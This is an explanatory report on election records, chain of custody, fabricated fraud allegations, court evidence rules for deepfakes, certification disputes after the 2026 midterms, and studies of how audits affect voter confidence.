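The county did not keep most of the scanned images of its in-person ballots from the first count. A lawyer for the secretary of state attributed this to the way workers uploaded the scanners' memory cards. They had to select "Load Results File", but they could skip the separate option for images. Skipped images stayed on the card until someone reused it. An expert for the county argued that Georgia law didn't require officials to keep the images in 2020, but Bower points out that a state regulation did.

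Poll workers failed to sign tabulator tapes that covered about 315,000 ballots. The tapes are a paper backup that counties don't use to compile the official results. State investigators found that workers had scanned 3,182 ballot images twice during the recount, but couldn't tell whether those votes were counted twice. Philip Stark separately found evidence in 2022 that the reported totals included thousands of votes more than once.

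Double counting is a real failure, unlike a missing signature on a backup. But Biden won Georgia by nearly 12,000 votes. Even if all 3,182 duplicates had been counted and every one had been for him, subtracting them would still leave him ahead by more than 8,000. The analyst the FBI relied on estimated that the duplicates had favoured Trump.

Gaps like these help anyone who wants to fabricate evidence. A fake video of workers scanning ballots at midnight would be weak on its own, but someone could post it alongside the county's own admission about the unsigned tapes. A fact-checker would then have to start by conceding that the admission was genuine. The best defence is to explain an error when it happens. Colorado requires clerks to report a custody violation to the state within two business days, whereas the explanation for Fulton's missing images came at a hearing in May 2024, three and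 a half years after the election.

### When another authority takes the ballots

*Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026) reports that FBI agents took more than 650 boxes of 2020 records from Fulton County's election warehouse on 28 January 2026. The agent's affidavit relied on the gaps described above and on an old claim that "pristine," unfolded ballots were fake. State investigators had already examined that claim and could not substantiate it. The affidavit omitted this finding and the ordinary explanation for the missing images. Bower argued that the affidavit did not establish probable cause.

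Fulton County asked a federal court to order the return of the ballots. In the *Petitioners’ Supplemental Brief* (2026), its lawyers pointed out that the government had opened its criminal investigation only two weeks before the seizure. On 6 May, Judge J.P. Boulee let the government keep everything. He wrote that the seizure was "certainly not perfect" but that the county had not proved "callous disregard" for its rights or shown that it needed the originals, since it had copies (Brumback, 2026, *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County in Georgia*). He also called parts of the government's case "misleading" and "troubling", according to Democracy Docket's *Judge lets DOJ keep Fulton County ballots despite ‘misleading’ FBI affidavit claims*. The ruling concerned who could hold the records and made no finding of fraud. By late November the government had assigned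 about 260 analysts to check records, and prosecutors had charged nobody.

The State Election Board, whose majority is aligned with Trump, wants the records too. On 24 November, a state judge ordered the county to give the board unredacted copies, with limits on who could see them. She suspended the order the next day while the county appealed, as ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026) reported.

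The county can no longer confirm that the paper ballots are unaltered, because it no longer has them. It has only what the government described as a digital copy, which it can't compare with the originals. If investigators announced that they had found forged ballots in one of the boxes, the county could not prove what the box had held when it left the warehouse. Older records would help, because Georgia counted these votes three times, once by hand, before the FBI took the ballots.

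The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has a procedure for outside examiners that would reduce this problem. The person who collects an item signs a form describing the item and the condition of its seals, and leaves a copy of the form as a receipt. For digital media, specialists then make a copy without altering the original and calculate a "hash" of each, which is a string of characters computed from the data that changes if the data is altered. Matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the original.

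A seizure during a count would do far more damage. Suppose a candidate wins a state 55–45 and agents take a tenth of the ballots, which split the same way as the rest. An audit counts missing ballots against the winner, whose share would fall to 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%. The auditors could not confirm even a ten-point victory. A full hand count couldn't establish who won either while the agents held the ballots.

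Fulton County warned in court that its case could become a blueprint for seizing ballots during the midterms. Boulee noted that the 2026 seizure had not interfered with running or certifying the 2020 election, and KRDO reported that his analysis might have been different for an election in progress. In July, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described a scenario in which federal officers took ballot boxes on election night and broke the chain of custody, according to Roll Call. By late November, news organisations don't appear to have reported any federal seizure of midterm ballots. The government's other demands in 2026 also concerned finished elections. It subpoenaed records of an audit of the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, and demanded Wayne County, Michigan's 2024 ballots.

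### Copies in rival hands

The best protection against a dishonest custodian is a copy that somebody else holds. Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 is the clearest example. The country's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close. Poll workers and party witnesses sign it, and the witnesses may take copies home.

The electoral council, which President Nicolás Maduro's allies controlled, announced that he had won with about 51% of the vote but did not publish results for individual machines. The opposition had organised volunteers to collect the witnesses' copies of the tally sheets, and within days it had posted sheets from more than 80% of the machines. Those sheets showed about 67% of the vote for its candidate, Edmundo González, and about 30% for Maduro.

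The missing sheets could not have reversed that result. If the published sheets covered 83% of the votes, González would still have won about 56% of the whole vote (0.83 × 67%) even if every remaining vote had gone to Maduro.

The government claimed that the sheets were forgeries. Forging them would have meant inventing more than 20,000 documents that agreed with each other and carried the right codes and signatures. A panel of United Nations experts examined a small sample and found that it had the security features of genuine tally sheets. Maduro's party also had witnesses at polling places, so it could have published its own copies to expose any forgery. The council never released its results machine by machine, which could have settled the question.

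AI makes it much easier to produce a convincing picture of a tally sheet, but it can't change the copies that rivals already hold. This protection depends on witnesses getting their copies before anyone knows which result needs changing. The sheets also prove only what the machines reported, so people still need paper ballots to check whether the machines counted correctly. Despite the proof from the tally sheets, Maduro began another term in January 2025.

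American election offices could copy much of this cheaply. Many polling places already post their totals tapes when they close. If poll workers signed every tape and each party photographed it, an official who later altered a total would have to explain why it differed from both parties' photographs. Such photographs would also have made Fulton County's unsigned tapes harder to exploit in allegations of fraud.

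### Digital records and the secret ballot

Election offices can protect a custody log in a similar way, by calculating a hash for each entry that also covers the previous entry's hash, and sending the latest one to both parties every evening. If someone later rewrote an entry, every hash after it would change, and the parties would notice. But a hash can't show that an entry was true when someone made it, so this check would not have caught Mesa County's false badge record.

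Cameras can add a digital signature to their footage. If someone circulates a clip of workers moving boxes and cuts out the part where they check the seals, the county can release the signed original, and anyone can verify that it hasn't changed since the camera recorded it. Signed footage helps less against a fabricated scene set in a room without a camera, because the county has no original to show. Gaps in the recording would also invite suspicion, so a county that promises continuous footage needs spare cameras and storage.

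The most ambitious option is to publish an image or a vote record for every ballot so that outsiders can repeat the count. Like Georgia's image audits, such a count depends on files that the voting system itself creates. Such detailed records can also reveal how people voted.

Georgia releases vote records on request, without names. Its scanners are supposed to shuffle the records, but researchers showed in 2022 that the shuffling could be reversed on some machines. State officials mostly dismissed the flaw as too convoluted to exploit, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weaknesses in system* (2026). In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer (2026) exploited the flaw in a few hours with $20 worth of AI tools. He had no background in security research, yet he recovered the order in which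 voters had cast 1.52 million ballots in the May 2026 primary.

The public files alone identified the ballots of about 1% of the early in-person voters he analysed, because each was the only person of their party and ballot type to vote in their precinct on a given day. With additional public records, he matched most of the 650 early voters in Heard County to a specific ballot. A reader objected that people don't always scan their ballots in the order they check in, and that nobody can confirm a match without exposing a voter. This is a good reason to doubt some individual matches, but it is less reassuring about coercion, because an employer or a violent spouse can frighten someone without being certain how they voted.

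A software update that fixes the shuffling has been available since 2023. In a comment on Springer's article, computer scientist David Jefferson suggested the simpler remedy of sorting the records by the votes on them, which erases the order in which people voted. If the records still show the precinct, party and date, neither remedy protects someone who was the only Democrat to vote in a precinct that day, so officials would have to merge small groups before publishing.

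Voters can also deliberately make their own ballots identifiable. If a ballot has ten minor contests with two candidates each, and voters can leave any of them blank, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) ways to fill them in. Someone buying votes for governor could assign each seller a different pattern and look for it in the published records.

An office could avoid most of this by publishing only a hash of the complete file before an audit, then letting accredited observers from each party inspect the records under a court order or a confidentiality agreement. The hash would prevent officials from changing the file afterwards without detection. But the public would have to rely on the observers' word, and a voter who distrusts both parties would have less to check for herself.

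## Answering a fabricated allegation before the public, in court and at certification

Good records help against a false allegation only after someone finds the relevant record and shows it to the voters, judge or certification board who must decide. Each needs a different amount of proof by a different date.

### Which record answers which allegation

The table pairs common allegations with the records used to test them. The times are rough estimates for an office that keeps its records in order.

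| Allegation | Records that test it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A video shows a worker destroying mail ballots | The county's real envelopes and ballots, the log of envelopes received, the date when staff started opening them | Hours |
| A leaked memo describes a cover-up | The supposed author's files and public denial | Hours |
| A fake audit report names a different winner | The real auditors' results, random seed and list of sampled ballots | Hours if the real audit has ended, weeks if not |
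| Workers added ballots overnight | Voters checked in and envelopes accepted, compared with ballots counted | Hours for a rough comparison, weeks for the full canvass |
| Ineligible people voted | Registration, citizenship and death records | Hours for one named person, weeks for a long list |
| Machines switched votes in a named contest | The paper ballots, read by hand | Weeks |
| "The machines rigged it", with no place or contest | None | Too vague to refute |

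Officials and fact-checkers can answer a claim within hours if it conflicts with an existing record. In November 2026, people shared a press conference video as proof that investigators had just uncovered a huge voter registration scheme in Pennsylvania. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) traced the video to 2024 and found that the case had ended more than six months before the midterms. Around the same time, a forged post showed Trump declaring victory and calling the count a waste of time. Fact-checkers searched his account and an archive of it and found no such post, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026).

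A quick denial can leave some questions unanswered. On election day, Fulton County, Georgia, said it had not sent texts telling some voters that their polling places had changed. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reported that nobody knew who had sent them or whether the sender meant to deceive.

Claims about the count take longer to answer because the best evidence is the paper ballots. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Claims That Early Voters' Ballots Were Switched* (2026) addressed one such claim on 22 October, about Florida, Ohio, Texas and other states. Election offices generally don't release counts of early ballots until the polls close, so such a claim can circulate for nearly two weeks before anyone can compare a machine's total with the ballots.

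The more specific a fabricated allegation is, the easier it is to refute. Naming a polling place makes a story more believable, but it also shows officials which poll book to check. AI tools make it easy to add local details, but each one could prove false. When an allegation has no details, the most useful reply is probably to ask for a place, a contest and a number of votes.

### Bucks County, October 2024

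On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, a video appeared on X showing a person opening mail ballots. The person tore up the ballots marked for Trump while cursing him, and put those marked for Kamala Harris back in their envelopes. A sticky note reading "Yardley Borough" indicated that the scene was in Bucks County in Pennsylvania, one of the most closely contested states.

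The county's board of elections, made up of two Democrats and a Republican, declared the video fake within about three hours. Tuquero (2024), in *Video doesn’t show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*, explains that the envelopes in the video were glossy and the wrong shade of green. The county's real envelopes are matte, with a punched hole that lets workers see whether the inner secrecy envelope is there. Anyone could compare them, because the county had posted a video of its real mail ballots on 17 September.

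The county's Republican Party, whose candidate was the supposed victim, also pointed out that no employee matched the person in the video and that nobody had opened any mail ballots yet. The district attorney's office and the Yardley police concluded the same day that someone had fabricated the video. The office wouldn't list all the inconsistencies it had found, for fear of helping copycats. That precaution is reasonable, but it means doubters have to trust the investigators, which the evidence from the envelopes doesn't require.

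On 25 October, three federal agencies, including the FBI, announced that Russia had made and spread the video. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who later traced the 2026 videos about Senate candidates, had already linked it to the Storm-1516 network. His best evidence was that the account that posted it had also been the first to share a false accusation against Tim Walz. He also mentioned the actor's accent, which is much weaker evidence.

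The video was still being shared as real after the board denied it, in a post Tuquero checked that was dated 25 October, the day after the board's statement. Michigan Public's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* puts the video's total views on X in the hundreds of thousands. No published figure seems to separate the views before the denial from those after it, so it's unclear how much the fast response helped.

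Two forensics experts thought people had staged the scene without AI. One of them, Siwei Lyu, said he knew of no public AI model that could produce such believable hand movements. Newer video tools have made that clue far less useful. Someone making the same video today could also copy the envelopes from the county's own footage. The mismatch that exposed the 2024 video was its makers' mistake, and officials can't count on the next fabricator to make a similar one.

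The Republicans' point about timing would have applied even to a more convincing fake. Pennsylvania doesn't let counties open mail ballots before the morning of election day, so a video from October can't show a worker opening them as part of the job. The same video would be harder to refute if it appeared on election night, because staff would have to compare the envelopes they had logged with the ballots they had counted or rejected, and look for a shortfall.

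### What a court requires

A losing candidate who takes a fraud claim to court has to prove it. American courts generally presume that officials reported the result correctly. In most states the challenger must also show that the problem affected enough votes to change the outcome or put it in doubt. If a worker tore up 30 ballots, that would be a crime but not grounds for overturning a contest decided by 5,000 votes.

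Before a court can weigh a video or document, the party offering it has to authenticate it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901, which many states have copied, requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. That evidence can come from a witness who filmed the scene or from details in the recording.

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court applied its state's version of the rule in *State v. Amyda*, a sexual abuse case. The police never found the device that had recorded the video or established the file's history. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to satisfy the rule. The defendant argued that AI can now fabricate such videos, but he offered no evidence that anyone had fabricated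 this one.

That ruling helps an election office with genuine security footage, because under the same rule a challenger couldn't exclude the footage just by calling it a deepfake. It offers less protection against fabricated footage, because anyone can find out what a county's ballots and counting room look like, whereas a stranger was unlikely to know what the victim's bedroom looked like. A witness who falsely swears to have filmed a well-made fake could probably get it admitted, and the other side would then have to discredit it at trial.

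Judges and investigators can act on evidence before anyone authenticates it. A federal judge wrote in an *Order granting motion for summary judgment* (2026) that parties need not authenticate evidence at that stage, when a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. The party must still be able to present the evidence properly later, and speculation isn't enough. Criminal investigators can act on even less. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to someone's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. In an election dispute, a fake too weak to win a lawsuit could still help someone obtain a warrant to seize ballots.

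### Proposed rules for AI-made evidence

The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI for about three years and has drafted two rules. Neither is in force.

Draft Rule 901(c) would require a party who calls an item a deepfake to offer enough evidence to support that finding, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. The committee has not approved the draft but has kept it in reserve so that it can act quickly if deepfakes become a problem in court, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

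Judges have rarely had to deal with alleged deepfakes so far. In a survey cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. This supports the committee's caution, but the count excludes any fake that nobody challenged.

Draft Rule 707 covers material that everyone agrees came from AI. The latest version, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), applies to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods applied reliably. That would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and the party would also have to give the other side reasonable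 notice.

In an election case, Rule 707 might matter more than the rule about deepfakes. A campaign could ask a chatbot to compare two versions of a state's voter file and submit the result as proof that thousands of votes were illegal. The campaign would then have to defend the method, and analyses like those made after the 2020 election would often fail at that point.

The committee published an earlier version in August 2025 and received mixed comments. Some critics thought the phrase "machine-generated" covered too much, so the new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that oversees it sent the rule back for more work in June 2026. LCJ, a lobby group that works on civil litigation rules, lists questions in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*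 for a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed. Federal rules usually take more than two years from publication to taking effect, so neither is likely to apply to disputes over the 2028 election. In any case, most election contests go to state courts, which have their own rules.

Better rules may not be enough if people can't tell real recordings from fake ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a paper arguing that the whole system of authentication assumes people can tell the difference. Election disputes are easier than most because a judge can often compare a document with other copies instead of relying on its appearance.

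### Kenya's result forms

Kenya's Supreme Court answered a fabricated allegation in 2022. The electoral commission had declared William Ruto the winner of the 9 August presidential election with 50.49% of the vote, against 48.85% for Raila Odinga. Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result. Officials at each of about 46,000 polling stations had counted the ballots and written the totals on a paper form, Form 34A. They gave copies to the candidates' agents and sent an image of the form to a public website.

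Odinga's side alleged that intruders had intercepted the images and replaced them with altered ones before they appeared online. As proof, his witnesses offered computer logs and copies of forms with different totals, which they said came from polling-station agents. In Kenya, the petitioner in such a case must prove the claim to a standard higher than in an ordinary civil suit but lower than in a criminal trial.

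The court's registrar supervised a recount at 15 polling stations and an examination of the commission's computer systems and the paper forms. The forms on the website matched the paper originals and the certified copies, but the forms from Odinga's witnesses did not. The judges also found that some of the logs dated from the 2017 election or were forgeries. On 5 September they unanimously upheld Ruto's victory. Odinga said he respected the court's opinion but strongly disagreed with it.

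The recount alone would have been weak evidence. Ruto needed more than half of the vote to avoid a runoff, and he passed that mark by about 70,000 votes. A forger who moved 50 votes from Odinga to Ruto on each form could have produced that margin with about 1,400 forms. A random sample of 15 stations would have had only about a 37% chance of including at least one of them. The stronger evidence was that Odinga's campaign produced no credible set of mismatches, even though it could compare the forms on the website with its own agents' copies at every station where it had an agent.

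The same court had annulled the 2017 presidential election. In that election, the commission announced a winner before it had all the polling station forms, and it failed to give the court full access to its servers. Judges who rely on matching records to uphold a result may also annul one if officials can't produce those records.

### Fraud claims after the 2026 midterms

Trump at first accepted the Democrats' victory in November 2026. He told the New York Times on election night that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", and News From The States' *Trump accepts the blue tsunami, despite months of election legal battles, threats* (2026) reported the next day that he was not alleging fraud. He reversed himself on 9 November, asking in a post quoted in AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026) whether anybody believed the election was honest.

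Trump gave three reasons: the polls had been wrong, some "dumps" of early votes had been too large to overcome, and the machines mattered more than the voters. A polling error isn't evidence about the count. Counties often report early votes in one large batch, and staff can compare any batch with the number of people who voted early. Trump didn't name a specific batch or machine. Georgia's audit, which ended nine days later, is strong evidence against a general claim about machines, at least in that state.

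In Texas, the Potter County Republican Party sued before the election to block certification unless officials counted every paper ballot by hand. *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification* (Rivas, 2026), published by a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, quotes the opinion that ended the case on 24 November. The plaintiffs had first argued that AI, hacking and foreign interference made the state's audits inadequate. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk called this "speculation layered on speculation" and found no proof that an adversary had ever affected a Texas ballot. He was right to separate the possibility of an attack from proof that one had happened. AISI's tests show that AI models can break into a hardened network, but they aren't evidence that anyone broke into one in Texas.

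After the election, the plaintiffs mainly objected that counties investigate gaps between voter records and ballot totals in different ways, citing a preliminary gap of more than 4,000 ballots in Harris County. Kacsmaryk dismissed the case for lack of standing because they hadn't shown a concrete injury of their own. He ruled that gaps elsewhere didn't establish an injury in Potter County, so he didn't have to determine what had caused them. The Harris County gap was far too small to have changed the Senate contest, but it can be explained only from the county's reconciliation records.

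Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) goes too far when it says that courts "found no irregularities", because the Texas court never examined the ballots. When a judge dismisses a case at this stage, officials can fairly say that the challengers failed to prove anything, but they can't cite the ruling as proof that the count was right.

Alaska's Senate contest drew federal attention because the Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, shared the ballot with another candidate of the same name. The Trump administration sued to delay certification if the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Dismisses Trump Admin Attempt to Delay Certification if Peltola Wins* reports that Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed the suit two days before the election. Criminal investigations continued. *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting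 the clock for challenges and recounts* (Stone, 2026) reports that the investigations and the lawsuit had put certification in doubt for a time. The state certified the result on 23 November, ahead of schedule.

Trump had also demanded on 5 November that votes for two minor candidates go to someone else. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) gives final totals of 144,486 votes (50.14%) for Peltola and 131,965 for Sullivan, which leaves about 11,700 for all the other candidates. The demand could not have changed the result, because Sullivan would still have lost by about 800 votes if he had received all of them.

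### Certification as a duty

Certification is generally a legal duty, although board members sometimes treat their vote as a judgement on whether they trust the election. Karalunas (2024), in *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States*, explains that state laws both require officials to certify and provide safeguards in case someone refuses. The usual remedy is a court order. In 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and two of the three complied.

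A board that has a duty to certify can still correct errors. During the canvass, its members can ask why totals disagree, have a batch scanned again, and record their concerns. But a county board has no witnesses under oath, no rules of evidence and little time. If two members of a three-person board could withhold a county's results because of a video they had just seen, a fabricator would need to persuade only two people to put every vote in the county at risk. Courts can hear the same allegation after certification and require the challenger to prove it.

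Republicans on the boards of six Colorado counties refused to sign the midterm results. Robinson (2026), in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, reports that the refusals had no effect, because state law requires only a majority of each board to sign. In El Paso County, for example, the board consists of the clerk and one representative of each major party. The secretary of state certified the statewide results on 27 November.

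Some of those who refused to certify gave little or no reason. The Jefferson County party chair said he couldn't get an answer to a question, but didn't say what the question was. The Arapahoe County member gave no public reason, and had told people who asked about his refusal after the summer primary that he didn't owe them one. *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026) notes that board members in the state also refused in 2023 and 2024.

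Boulder County's Republicans made a better argument, that the risk-limiting audit had covered only contests with wide margins and that the board couldn't check chain of custody, signatures or software security. Their representative, David Brown, said he had no evidence of wrongdoing, but wrote that certification "implies confidence" and that confidence requires verification. He is right that an audit of the votes doesn't test custody or signatures. Refusing to sign doesn't test them either, and it suggests to the public that the board found something wrong.

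The disagreement is partly about what a signature means. A certificate could list the checks the board made, such as comparing the number of voters with the number of ballots and reviewing the audit, and name the office responsible for each remaining check. A sceptical member could then sign it without vouching for software that nobody on the board had examined. A member who still refused would have to say which listed check had failed.

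### Minutes against weeks

A fabricated video can reach its audience long before the best evidence is ready. In 2026, Trump revived his fraud claims six days after the election. Georgia's auditors finished on the fifteenth day, Colorado announced its audit result on the sixteenth, and Kacsmaryk ruled on the twenty-first.

To illustrate the effect of delay, suppose that half of a clip's remaining views occur in every six-hour period (the numbers are invented). A denial after three hours comes before 71% of the views, a denial after a day comes before only 6%, and an audit two weeks later comes before almost none. The audit can still persuade a judge or a certification board, but most people who saw the clip will have stopped paying attention to the allegation.

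Officials therefore have to answer in stages, as evidence becomes available. If a video appears to show workers adding ballots, staff might confirm within an hour whether the room and equipment are theirs. By the next morning they could compare check-ins with the number of ballots scanned, and the canvass and audit would test the result later. The first statement should cover only what they have checked. The Bucks County board could safely say within hours that the envelopes weren't its own. If a county announces that "nothing happened" and then finds that something did, people will have good reason to doubt its later denials, even if they are true.

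Officials need to respond to real problems as quickly as to fabricated allegations. In Westchester County, New York, a programming error stopped scanners from accepting ballots on the morning of the midterms, so voters put their completed ballots in bags for later counting. AP reports that a judge then let officials move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse. A genuine clip of workers carrying bags of ballots away at night would look much like the fraud that people imagine. The court's permission is a dated public record, which officials can post before anyone posts such a clip.

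Someone could also release a fake on the day of the certification deadline, when nobody has time to investigate. The board's duty to certify limits the damage, because certification goes ahead and the allegation moves to court. In Alaska, certification starts the period for challenges, and Senate candidates had 5 days to request a recount and 10 days to contest the result. Kenya's court had only 14 days to decide its case. Honest challengers with real evidence face the same deadlines, so an office that is slow to release its poll books and custody logs may harm them most.

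## Whether audits and recounts raise public confidence

Officials often defend audits by saying that they reassure voters as well as catch errors. If so, voters should be more confident in states that require audits. In an Emory University honours thesis, *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, Gerenday (2022) looked for that pattern in national surveys from 2016 and 2020 and didn't find it. The comparison is crude, because an audit can't reassure people who have never heard of it. Experiments avoid this problem by telling people about an audit and then asking what they think.

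### Which features of an audit matter

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two kinds of experiment from a single YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans, conducted in the week of 27 February 2023.

In a factorial experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a text that differ in chosen details, so any difference in the answers comes from those details. Everyone in this experiment read that the Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Two more groups read what the second group read, and also that one state had found a difference in its total vote, given as 0.02% to one group and 1% to the other.

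News of an audit alone had no measurable effect. The versions with a number raised confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, by 0.060 for the 0.02% difference and 0.055 for the 1% difference, on what appears to be a 0-to-1 scale. That is about 0.16 or 0.17 standard deviations, roughly as much as four fraud tweets lowered confidence in the experiment after the 2018 midterms. No version significantly changed answers about the election's accuracy and security, or about whether officials had counted votes as voters intended. The two positive results are also fragile, because they are only two of nine comparisons and the one for the 1% difference is not significant if the analysis includes people who failed the attention checks.

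Party made a far larger difference than reading about an audit. Among people who read nothing about an audit, Democrats scored 0.45 higher on confidence than Republicans, over seven times the largest overall audit effect. The 1% version raised independents' confidence by 0.22 but barely moved supporters of either party. The figure for independents is uncertain because the group was small.

In a separate question about larger errors, Candidate A won by 1,000 votes and an audit then found a difference of 10, 100 or 500 votes. Confidence was 0.05 lower with a difference of 100 than with 10, and 0.15 lower with 500, although A would still have won in every case. This seems reasonable, since an office that miscounts by half the margin may have made other mistakes.

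The other main experiment was a conjoint, a design that market researchers use to find out which product features people care about. Each person read descriptions of three pairs of invented counties, all of which had audited an election, and chose the county in each pair whose results inspired more confidence. The researchers assigned the counties' features at random, so they could isolate a feature's effect by comparing how often people chose counties with it and without it. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

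| Feature of the county | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the audit results publicly, instead of keeping them from the public | +22 | +23 | +24 |
| Gave the results to the media, instead of keeping them from the public | +18 | +17 | +19 |
| Audited 10% of ballots, instead of 1% | +15 | +18 | +12 |
| Used an outside contractor, instead of local officials | +3 | +12 | −5 |
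| Found 100 discrepancies, instead of none | +1 | +7 | −4 |
| Had a Republican winner, instead of a Democrat | −2 | +15 | −14 |

The +1 and −2 for everyone and the −4 for Democrats could be due to chance. Publishing the results mattered most, and about equally to both parties. The choice of auditor had little effect overall because Democrats and Republicans responded in opposite ways. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this split to two reviews of the 2020 election that Republican legislators had commissioned, one from the company Cyber Ninjas in Arizona and one from a former state supreme court justice in Wisconsin. Republicans were also more likely to choose a county whose audit had found 100 discrepancies. Perhaps they took a few errors as a sign that the auditors had looked carefully, but the survey had no question about this.

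Every county in the conjoint experiment had held an audit, so it can rank audits but can't show that holding one raises confidence. *Trust in the Count*, the version by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues that *Public Opinion Quarterly* accepted, keeps the working paper's main conclusion that how officials conduct an audit matters more than what they find. It adds that Democrats and Republicans are similarly receptive to information about audits, and that the results reinforce the expectation that audits increase trust. The working paper was more cautious and called the positive effect "very weak". Its figures are much stronger evidence for the advice to publish results than for the claim that audits raise trust.

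### Showing people a real audit

Two other projects showed people real audit results instead of a sentence about an imaginary audit. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested a public website, or "dashboard", that shows images of ballots from Leon County, Florida, alongside the results of the county's audit. Some of the 2,439 Florida voters in the experiment saw the dashboard, others saw the ordinary audit report from their own county, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in the count in Leon County, their own county, the state and the nation.

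Case and colleagues conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the format matters. They note that counties usually publish either dense tables or very little, and they call interactive formats promising. Some of the researchers helped build the dashboard, so an independent test would be useful. The team plans to repeat the study in other states and compare different designs.

The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes a larger experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in the ten days before the 2024 presidential election. Some people saw a one-page graphic that explained the process of a real audit in an example jurisdiction, its results, or both. A control group saw a graphic about recycling. All the audit graphics raised confidence in the example jurisdiction. The one that explained the process in simple steps raised it most, and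 the one that gave only the results raised it least. Independents responded more than Democrats or Republicans did.

Seeing the graphic did not make people more confident about elections in their own area, their state or the nation. This limits what a county can achieve by auditing well, because voters on the losing side mostly doubt counts in other places. But the example jurisdiction's audit did reassure some participants about that jurisdiction, even though most presumably had no connection with it. A national dispute usually centers on a few large counties in a few close states, so clear summaries from those counties might ease doubts about their counts if people elsewhere saw them.

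### How voters judge a small sample

Few voters know how audits work. In the survey by Jaffe and colleagues, about half of respondents said they didn't know how many states hold them. Most Republicans thought that more than 5% of ballots are miscounted on average, whereas the 2020 audits shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007%. Even so, a large majority of respondents agreed that audits are effective at finding errors.

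RLAs are especially hard to explain because they can confirm a winner from very few ballots. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, suspected that this would put people off. They asked 105 Americans to imagine an election with about 3 million voters and a lead of up to 20 percentage points. After reading that officials would check a sample whose size depended on the margin, 70% thought the audit would or might strengthen their confidence. The researchers then revealed the sample size, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 ballots, and asked again. This time 44% gave a positive answer, and a third of all participants had switched from positive to negative. Among the 23 Republicans, positive answers fell from 20 to 9.

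Before participants saw the actual sample size, they suggested their own. The median suggestion was 6.9% of the ballots, or about 207,000. Only 5 of the 83 people who gave a usable answer suggested a sample no larger than the audit needed. Nearly everyone who ended up with a negative view said the sample was too small.

The study has several weaknesses. It had few participants, and they were younger and better educated than most voters. Nobody explained to them why a small sample can be enough. No comparison group answered the question twice without seeing the number. Participants also read a misleading description, in which the auditors were "99% certain that the election outcome is correct". A 1% risk limit doesn't mean that, so participants who distrusted the 99% had reason to.

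Still, the main result agrees with the conjoint, in which auditing 10% of the ballots instead of 1% made a county clearly more attractive. People judge an audit by the share of ballots it covers, although in a large contest that share barely affects the strength of the evidence. Denver's auditors needed only 523 of nearly 394,000 ballots in 2020. Georgia's batch comparisons cover far more ballots than is statistically necessary, which may reassure more people. Dalela and colleagues suggest auditing more ballots than necessary, or replacing one national audit with many local ones.

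Better wording may also help. Verified Voting's *Bridging the knowledge gap* (2026) summarises a study from early 2024 with eight focus groups in four swing states, a survey of 800 likely voters and an online discussion among election officials. Hardly any of the voters knew what an RLA was. After learning about the method, 61% of those surveyed wanted it in their state and 14% did not, according to Verified Voting's *Paper Ballots and Audits* (2025). Republicans and independents became notably more favourable. However, Verified Voting campaigns for these audits, and a voter in a real dispute would also hear from people who call them worthless.

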